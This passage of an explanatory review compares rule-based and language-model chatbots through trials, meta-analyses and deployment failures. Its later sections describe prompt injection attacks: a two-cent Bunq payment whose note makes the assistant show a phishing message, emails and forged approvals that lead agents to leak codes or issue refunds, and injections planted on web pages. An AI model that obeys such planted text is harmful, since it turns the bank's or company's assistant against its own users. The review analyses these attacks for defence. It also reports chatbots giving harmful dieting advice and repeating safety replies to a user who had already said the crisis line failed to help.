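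Al Owayyed and colleagues recruited 37 people with university degrees through a research website. Participants spent 15 minutes with each version, in random order, and rated both on scales from −3 to 3.

| Average rating | Rule-based | Hybrid | Estimated probability that the hybrid rates higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.84 | 2.01 | 84.5% |
| Attitude to the virtual child | 0.13 | 0.86 | 98.8% |
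| Human-like behaviour | 0.35 | 0.79 | 97.5% |
| Natural behaviour | −0.19 | 0.14 | 90.5% |

The difference in attitude is fairly convincing, and 26 of the 37 participants preferred the hybrid when asked to choose. Engagement was high with both versions and may have had little room to increase. Al Owayyed and colleagues suggest that people find helping a distressed child absorbing, whichever software plays the child.

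The hybrid took 15 to 25 seconds to reply, so the researchers slowed the rule-based version to match. This was sensible for comparing the content of the replies, but it removed the rule-based design's speed, one of its practical advantages. Although the delays matched, ten people complained about slow replies from the rule-based version, compared with six for the hybrid, perhaps because a wait is more annoying when the answer is poor.

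The experiment did not measure whether participants became better counsellors. A more believable child should make practice more realistic. But the hybrid can also continue a conversation after a trainee says something outside the lesson, which might help or distract the trainee. The participants were not helpline volunteers, though the researchers chose people with a similar level of education.

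In surveys, too, a pleasant conversation may not serve its purpose. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) tests a chatbot that asks fixed questions on topics such as the economy and people's jobs, then asks some respondents a follow-up question based on their first answer. It measures both the quality of the data and the respondents' experience, including ease and frustration. Both measures are needed because a follow-up may give the researcher a more useful answer but make the survey more tiresome for the respondent.

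### Fixed steps and natural conversation

Woebot, the diet chatbot and Lilobot all kept their fixed logic when researchers added a language model. *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid chatbot with purely prompt-driven ones. The researchers randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to use one of three versions of a self-help therapy chatbot for eight days. All three versions used GPT-4o.

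The first version divided the therapy into 12 steps, each with its own prompt. Software moved the user to the next step once a language model judged that they had said enough. The second version put the same prompts and exercises into one long system prompt, and the third had no therapy instructions.

Users rated the step-by-step version most natural, at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.04 for the long prompt and 3.21 for the uninstructed model. This difference remained significant after correcting for the number of measures. The three versions did not differ significantly on trust, empathy, memory, satisfaction, off-topic replies or ease of use. The uninstructed model had the highest average for empathy, but this could easily be due to chance.

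The most rigid design felt the most natural, probably because it wrote shorter messages. They averaged 230 characters, compared with 409 with the long prompt and 635 with no instructions, and people rarely write 600 characters at a time when chatting. A builder could ask for short messages in an ordinary system prompt, but the experiment did not test whether this would work equally well.

The step-by-step version also kept summaries of earlier conversations and chose exercises to suit each user, so the fixed steps were only one of several differences between the versions. The trial therefore can't establish Elahimanesh and colleagues' conclusion that the architecture is as critical as the prompt. But it does give some reassurance to a bank that wants the step-by-step design for compliance, since fixed steps needn't make a conversation feel stilted if a language model writes the replies.

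### Pooled trials of depression and anxiety

Single trials of this size can miss real benefits, so researchers often combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) combined nine studies of rule-based chatbots and six of chatbots built on language models. They measured improvement with Hedges' *g*, the difference between the chatbot group and its comparison group, expressed in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

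| Improvement over the comparison group | Studies | Estimated *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, rule-based | 8 | 0.266 | 0.020 to 0.512 |
| Depression, language model | 3 | 0.407 | −0.734 to 1.550 |
| Anxiety, rule-based | 8 | 0.147 | −0.073 to 0.367 |
| Anxiety, language model | 5 | 0.711 | −0.334 to 1.760 |

The estimated benefit for depression is larger with language models, but it is too uncertain to show that they work better. Its interval ranges from substantial harm to a very large benefit because only three studies reported depression. Three results give little idea of how much a fourth might differ, so the margin of error in a simple average is 4.3 times the standard error, compared with about 2 times when there are many studies.

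The pooled studies don't show which design works better, even though only the rule-based chatbots had a statistically significant effect on depression. The comparison depends on the difference between the two designs' effects. Du and colleagues estimate that the rule-based effect is 0.095 lower, with an interval from 0.754 lower to 0.565 higher.

More studies would narrow the interval, but the comparison would still be indirect. The trials in the meta-analysis compared chatbots with waiting lists, self-help books or human staff rather than with each other. Suppose one chatbot beats a waiting list by 0.3 and another beats a self-help book by 0.2. The second may well be the better treatment, because the book probably helps too.

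Comparison groups vary widely between recent trials. Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, compared a rule-based chatbot with a waiting list in a trial of 285 adults. Depressive symptoms in the chatbot group had improved by 0.26 standard deviations after ten days, but at the last follow-up the improvement did not differ significantly from the waiting-list group's. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared a generative app with a digital workbook for six weeks in 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Even precise results from these trials would not show which chatbot works better, because the users, the length of treatment and the alternative all differ.

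The differences are greater still for anxiety. Several of the language-model studies compared a chatbot with nurses or doctors, and some of these involved patients about to have an operation. A chatbot's high score for explaining an operation to a nervous patient is hardly evidence that it can teach someone to manage their anxiety over several weeks.

Reviewers disagree about which chatbots count as rule-based. According to *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, one review classed Woebot as retrieval-based, meaning it selects prepared replies, while another called it AI-driven. Both labels are defensible for a chatbot that uses machine learning to interpret messages but doesn't generate its replies. Pooled results can therefore change depending on how reviewers classify a single well-known product.

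In *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared treatment completion in eight trials, grouped by chatbot design. Completion did not differ significantly between chatbots with fixed scripts and those with trained classifiers or similar methods. The comparison left out language models because everyone in one trial's chatbot group had finished. Huang and colleagues used odds ratios, which depend on dividing the number of people who finish by the number who drop out and are unusable when nobody drops out. The review is therefore not evidence that language models have no effect on completion.

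Huang and colleagues also found higher completion in trials of chatbots they rated as more emotionally responsive. They rated the chatbots from published descriptions, and few trials were in the high-scoring group, so this result is only a suggestion for future experiments to test.

### The outcomes that differ

People noticed a difference mostly in the conversation itself. They were more likely to agree that Woebot had understood them when a language model wrote the text, and they found the hybrid virtual child more human-like and more pleasant to deal with. In the therapy experiment with GPT-4o, adding fixed steps made the conversation feel more natural, so giving the model more freedom does not always make a conversation feel more natural.

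The experiments found no reliable difference in overall satisfaction, trust, emotional bond, diet or symptoms. The results for engagement depended on how the researchers measured it. Users of the virtual child rated the hybrid slightly higher, dieters with counselling used their chatbot on more days, and Woebot users had more sessions with the rule-based version.

Some differences that the trials didn't detect may be real but small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs about 390 people per version. Woebot's trial had about 80 per version, and the others had fewer. Woebot's trial would probably have detected a large improvement in satisfaction from generated text, but it could easily have missed a small one.

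The result on understanding is the most useful one for a bank, because a misread request wastes the customer's time even if a confirmation question catches the mistake. This supports using a language model to interpret messages, as CALM does, more than it supports letting one write every reply. But the therapy users were confirming a description of their feelings, whereas a bank's customers would be confirming an amount and a recipient. None of these experiments measured how often people completed a transaction correctly with each design, or how long it took them.

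## Deployed chatbots: failures, attacks and records of use

A deployed chatbot's mistakes affect people who never volunteered for a study. Courts, regulators, journalists and security testers have documented some of these mistakes. But companies seldom publish how their chatbots work, so it is often hard to tell which design was at fault.

### Wrong answers that nobody tried to provoke

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot wrote that a customer who had already travelled could apply for its lower fare for bereaved relatives within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied six days after the first booking. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading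 words" but refused a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company is responsible for everything on its website.

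The tribunal never established what kind of chatbot Air Canada used, although people often cite the case as a warning about language models. According to the decision, Air Canada gave no information on this. The conversation took place less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reply looks like a template, with a named form and a link to a standard page. The error is therefore at least as likely to have come from a badly worded template as from a language model inventing a policy.

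The chatbot's design did not affect the result, since Rivers would have applied the same rule to an ordinary web page. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never submitted as evidence, so the decision does not settle whether such terms could protect a company.

More is known about Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, because the organisations behind it disagreed in public. Researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, and wrote every reply in advance because they thought AI was not ready for these users. A company called Cass ran the chatbot and, in 2022, added a feature that let a generative model answer questions.

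In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa suggested losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than the body uses. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

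Cass's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the new feature. NEDA's chief executive said the charity was never told about it and would not have approved it. NEDA also said, in a statement printed in Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Either way, Tessa's experts had not approved the upgrade, and it removed the main benefit of a rule-based chatbot, which is that experts have approved every reply. Anyone who buys such a chatbot should probably require the supplier to ask permission before changing how it produces replies.

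Prewritten text may have caused an earlier failure. In October 2022, Tessa advised Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Cass said this wording was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. The psychologist who helped lead Tessa's original team denied that the team had written it. If Cass is right, somebody wrote a harmful template and no reviewer caught it. The wording disappeared soon after Ostroff complained, and such a removal is easier to ensure with a template than with a model.

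A more recent case shows that people can easily blame the wrong part of a hybrid chatbot. In February 2026, customers of Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, reported that its assistant, Olive, talked about its mother when they gave their date of birth. This followed an upgrade to Google's Gemini models, according to the AI Incident Database, a public list of AI failures. But Woolworths said that a team member had written the birthday replies several years earlier (RNZ, 2026), so they probably came from old rules that remained after the upgrade. This doesn't obviously explain one user's report that Olive also claimed to be a real person.

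Tests also found that Olive gave wrong prices for basic items. Uri Gal, a professor of information systems, suggests in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that the language model was poorly connected to current prices. Gal had no inside knowledge of the system, but this fault is common. Woolworths could fix the birthday replies by deleting them, but to prevent wrong prices it would need code that looks up each price and puts it into the reply, or at least checks the figure the model has written.

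### Bank customers caught in loops

A rigid chatbot can harm people without telling them anything false. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which handles complaints about banks and lenders, described how this happens in its 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance*. According to the report, about 98 million people, roughly 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The ten largest commercial banks all had chatbots, and much of the industry used simple rule-based ones with menus or keywords.

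One customer had a credit card payment due that day and could not reach anyone to take it. The chatbot kept repeating itself, and the customer expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another customer received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe. The chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account with the company.

Customers can get stuck in what the CFPB calls "doom loops" when their problem falls outside the chatbot's tasks and they have no way to reach a person. The bureau also warns that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. This is serious because banks must by law investigate disputes, and people with limited English are more likely to use the wrong words.

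The complaints rarely identify the chatbot's design. The CFPB quotes eight, and seven of them date from before ChatGPT's release, when few banks had chatbots that generated replies, so most of the seven were probably about rule-based chatbots. But two describe software that failed to load or froze, and the eighth may be about human staff, since the customer mentions several chat "agents" who promised to open a dispute.

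Eight complaints are not enough to estimate how many of the 98 million users got stuck. The CFPB also cites a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot were more frustrated afterward and 78% still needed a person. It took these figures from a magazine article about holiday customer service, so they deserve little weight.

A language model would probably recognise more disputes, but it could not have helped the customer who had no account. That customer needed a member of staff, or a tool that works for people who can't log in. A bank that uses a rule-based chatbot can also offer either of these, for example by transferring anyone who has received the same reply twice to a member of staff.

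### Two pranks and the trouble with incident lists

In December 2023 people discovered that a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a chatbot built on ChatGPT. One visitor got it to agree to sell a 2024 Tahoe for $1 and to call this "a legally binding offer". Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* reports that the offer was not binding. The supplier, Fullpath, shut the chatbot down on the dealer's website. Moffatt's claim succeeded partly because it was reasonable to believe Air Canada's chatbot, but it would be hard to argue that the visitor reasonably believed the $1 offer.

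A month later Ashley Beauchamp, who was trying to trace a missing parcel, got the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem criticising the company. DPD disabled the AI part of the chatbot and blamed a system update, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. In both cases the generated text was at fault, since a rule-based chatbot would send a rude poem only if somebody had written one for it. Both chatbots only produced words, and the main damage was embarrassment.

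Fullpath then published a count of failed attempts, which is very unusual. *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023), by the company's chief executive, reports 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things, of which 99% failed and about 30 succeeded. It also reports hundreds of hacking attempts, none successful. The account doesn't define an attempt or a failure, and the company had an obvious reason to count in its own favor. The Autopian's *There were more than 3000 attempts to hack dealerships AI chatbot* provides a little outside support, as its reporter tried two dealers' chatbots and couldn't get either to misbehave.

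Dealers still seem interested in chatbots despite the publicity. Fullpath's *AI Chat Impact Report* (2026) analyses 425,000 messages to AI chatbots at 776 North American dealerships.

Incident lists usually record successful attacks but not failed attempts or ordinary conversations, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A chatbot that fails once in a million conversations may have the same entries as one that fails once in a hundred.

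The lists also favour failures that are funny or shocking. Horwitz complains that videos of older chatbots doing silly things never made the news. This argument suits Fullpath, but it is probably true. People are more likely to share a screenshot of a chatbot swearing than a story about paying a late fee after half an hour stuck in a chatbot's loop. If prompt-driven chatbots have more entries than rule-based ones, that is only weak evidence that they fail more often.

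Entries can also be unreliable about causes. The one on Olive relies on a single report and points to the Gemini upgrade as the cause. *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), from the OECD's incident list, has a machine-written summary that attributes the swearing to the update. The summary mentions that Beauchamp was testing the chatbot's limits, but not that he had asked it to swear.

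### A two-cent payment at Bunq

In April 2026 security testers showed that a stranger's payment note could turn a real bank's assistant against its user. The bank was Bunq, which has more than 20 million customers, and the testers worked for Blue41, a security company. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe the attack:

1. The attacker sends the customer €0.02, with instructions to the assistant in the payment's description.
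2. The customer asks the assistant for an overview of recent transactions.
3. The software fetches the transactions, including the attacker's description, and adds them to the text the model reads.
4. The model follows the instructions and shows the customer a phishing message, which looks like a request from the bank to confirm their identity.

The message was dangerous whether or not the assistant could transfer money, because it appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions. A rule-based chatbot would also have displayed the attacker's text, but beside a two-cent payment from a stranger, which would presumably have made most people more suspicious.

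Bunq's existing guardrails caught a crude injection with high confidence but missed one written to resemble ordinary transaction data. The testers discussed remedies with the bank, such as leaving descriptions out of the model's input when the question doesn't require them, restricting links in replies and watching for unusual output. They then checked that the bank's changes had solved the problem.

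Restricting links is probably the most dependable of these remedies, because fixed code can remove any link to a site the bank hasn't approved, however the attacker words the note. It would not stop a message that gives a false phone number.

This was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme report no theft from a customer and no success rate. Blue41 had a reason to publicise the danger because it sells this kind of work, but the weakness was evidently real, since Bunq changed its system as a result.

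### Flaws in customer-service agents

Later in 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire reported a wider collection of flaws at DEF CON 34, a security conference in Las Vegas. He is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs programmes through which companies pay outsiders who find weaknesses in their systems, known as bug bounties. De Ceukelaire had earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends by testing companies' customer-service agents.

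*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) presents together flaws that have different causes. Some come from the language model, while others are ordinary failures to check who is asking.

| Flaw | Main cause | Possible without a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot accepts a forged sender's address as proof of identity | Missing identity check | Yes |
| An attacker gets around the limit on guesses at a security code | Weak identity check | Yes |
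| The back end misreads an email address and returns another customer's profile | Unsafe handling of input | Yes |
| An email makes the assistant pass on a security code that arrives later | Prompt injection, with too much access to the company's inbox | No |
| The chatbot offers a false discount that it found in a comment on the company's forum | Software treats a stranger's comment as company policy | Yes, if the chatbot searches the same pages |
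| A customer's email contains a forged approval, and the agent issues a refund | Software shows the forgery as a message from staff, and the model believes it | Yes, if code relies on the same record |

Programmers know how to prevent the first three. In one documented case, the testers took over an account through an automated phone line by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number, an attack that doesn't require a language model. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf*, makes the same distinction and advises companies to list every action their chatbot can take, then ask how it checks the sender for each one.

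The two kinds of flaw are worse together. An attacker may get into somebody else's account with a forged address, and a flexible model then makes it easy to request any action its tools can perform.

Some of the tests also weaken the case for human approval, because the same email can show a member of staff a harmless request and give the model different text. This is another reason for software to show staff the action they are approving, not just the message that prompted it.

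The bounties suggest that companies took at least some of these findings seriously. But Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't say how many chatbots they tested, and they mix confirmed findings with illustrations, so readers can't tell from their work what share of chatbots is vulnerable.

Ordinary software flaws can also do more damage than anything a chatbot writes. In 2018 attackers tampered with chatbot software on Ticketmaster UK's payments page so that it recorded what customers entered. They did not need to manipulate the chatbot through conversation. According to the CFPB, the breach affected 9.4 million people and exposed 60,000 payment cards.

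### Instructions planted on public web pages

Tests like those at Bunq show that indirect prompt injection can work, but not how often people try it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of an October 2025 copy of the public web, with pages at 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. They then checked the matches to exclude tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss such attacks.

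They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Searches of two other databases, which list internet-connected computers, brought the total to about 15,400.

The sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of the injections found in the web copy. Many operators apparently wanted to keep AI programs from using their content, or to detect those programs, rather than to harm the programs' users. The most common wording was an instruction to the model to produce random numbers. About 1,500 injections in the full collection were meant to improve somebody's reputation.

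The team also tested the injections on 13 models tasked with summarising web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received only a page's plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved, perhaps because the structure helps a model distinguish an instruction from the article.

A company's chatbot that reads only the company's own website is less exposed to injections from other sites' operators than to injections from visitors who can post on the company's pages. Visitors' posts accounted for only 220 of the injections in the copy of the web, although these were spread over 81 hosts.

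The search could find only phrases on its list, so it must have missed some injections. The note that got past Bunq's guardrails was written to avoid obvious attack phrases, and a search like this one would probably miss it. The count is a reasonable guide to crude injections on public pages, but a poor guide to careful ones or to injections in private material such as emails and payment notes.

### Subscribers who came back

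Most chatbot conversations involve no attack or public failure. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) covers 5,082 paying American subscribers to Mental, an app marketed mainly to men. Users choose a persona and a session length, then talk freely with a language model that draws on several kinds of therapy.

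Between October 2024 and March 2026, the subscribers completed 59,602 sessions, an average of 11.8 each, and rated them 4.5 out of 5 on average. Use varied widely, with 30.6% of subscribers having one session and 25.0% having ten or more. The published distribution implies that this most active quarter accounted for at least 78% of all sessions.

McAlister and colleagues also report that 92.6% of sessions were followed by another, but the share of subscribers who came back after their first session, 69.4%, is more informative. Every subscriber has exactly one last session, so an average of 11.8 sessions per person already implies that about 91% of sessions are followed by another. A few very frequent users can make this percentage high even if many others leave quickly.

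Ratings were optional, and users rated 58.3% of sessions. The study also left out 10,224 American users who had no paid subscription, about two-thirds of the total. People who tried the chatbot and disliked it would mostly be in that group. Among subscribers who described at least one session with the app's labels, 16.4% chose "Misunderstood me" at least once and 9.8% chose "Rigid", so using a language model doesn't entirely remove these complaints.

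The study doesn't show whether people's mental health improved. McAlister and colleagues point out that people who return often may be relying too much on the chatbot. They worked for a research company whose client makes the app, though they planned the analysis before seeing the data. The study also had no group using a rule-based chatbot, so it can't show that generated replies kept people coming back.

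### When a safety reply feels like rejection

For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries who had used general chatbots such as Pi and ChatGPT for their mental health. Most said the chatbots had helped them, and many felt deeply understood. Several had also tried rule-based apps and found them less satisfying; one, Barry, called them impersonal and "frustratingly dumb".

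A majority of participants also disliked the chatbots' safety guardrails. Some chatbots respond to signs of distress by showing a prewritten warning or directing the user to a professional. One participant, Anna, told a chatbot that a crisis line had already failed to help. The chatbot kept recommending professional help, and Anna had to argue with it to get any sympathy. Another participant, A.D., began avoiding subjects that might trigger a warning.

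Anna was using a language model, but her experience was much like that of the bank customers stuck in loops. A fixed reply can be a sensible safeguard at first but useless by the third time. A company can't simply remove it, because a generated reply to somebody in danger might be much worse. A better flow might offer the helpline once, ask whether the person has already tried it, and then offer a different service or a member of staff.

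These 19 people had chosen to use the chatbots, and most still used them several times a week, so they were probably more enthusiastic than average. One of them, Richard, had tried more than 50 times and found that the chatbot didn't help with intense emotions. The interviews took place by 2024, and newer models may handle distress differently. The interviews can show what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are.

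### How builders restrict their systems

After their chatbots failed, NEDA withdrew Tessa, DPD turned off the AI part of its chatbot, and Woolworths kept its language model but deleted some old rules. Banks were already adding language models before these failures. In October 2022, for example, Wells Fargo announced an assistant that would use one to process what customers typed, according to the CFPB.

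For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who had built 86 systems in service or on trial. The systems were agents, in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Some were customer-service chatbots, but many ran in the background or helped a company's own staff.

Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks and the model works within each one. Only one team let the model explore freely, in an isolated environment where other software checked the results. In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. About 52% served mainly employees, and 40% served outside customers.

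Systems for outside customers had especially tight restrictions, such as fixed sequences of actions, a limited set of documents to search and required human approval at important points. The teams said they chose these limits for reliability. Most treated security as a by-product of such restrictions, for instance by letting an agent read records but not change them.

This is fairly good evidence that hybrids are common in working systems, though the exact shares are less reliable. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating their numbers as estimates for the whole industry. The study covers April to November 2025, and models have improved greatly since, so some teams may now give them more freedom.

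The ten-step limit is also hard to interpret for chatbots. A customer typically replies after the model has made one or two tool calls, so a chatbot would stay below ten steps even without a limit. The use of fixed workflows is better evidence of how much builders trust the model.

The interviews also support the concern that a new model can break a working prompt. Some teams found that a newer, more capable model made their system worse because their prompts and tests depended on how the old one behaved. They kept the old model running alongside the new one.
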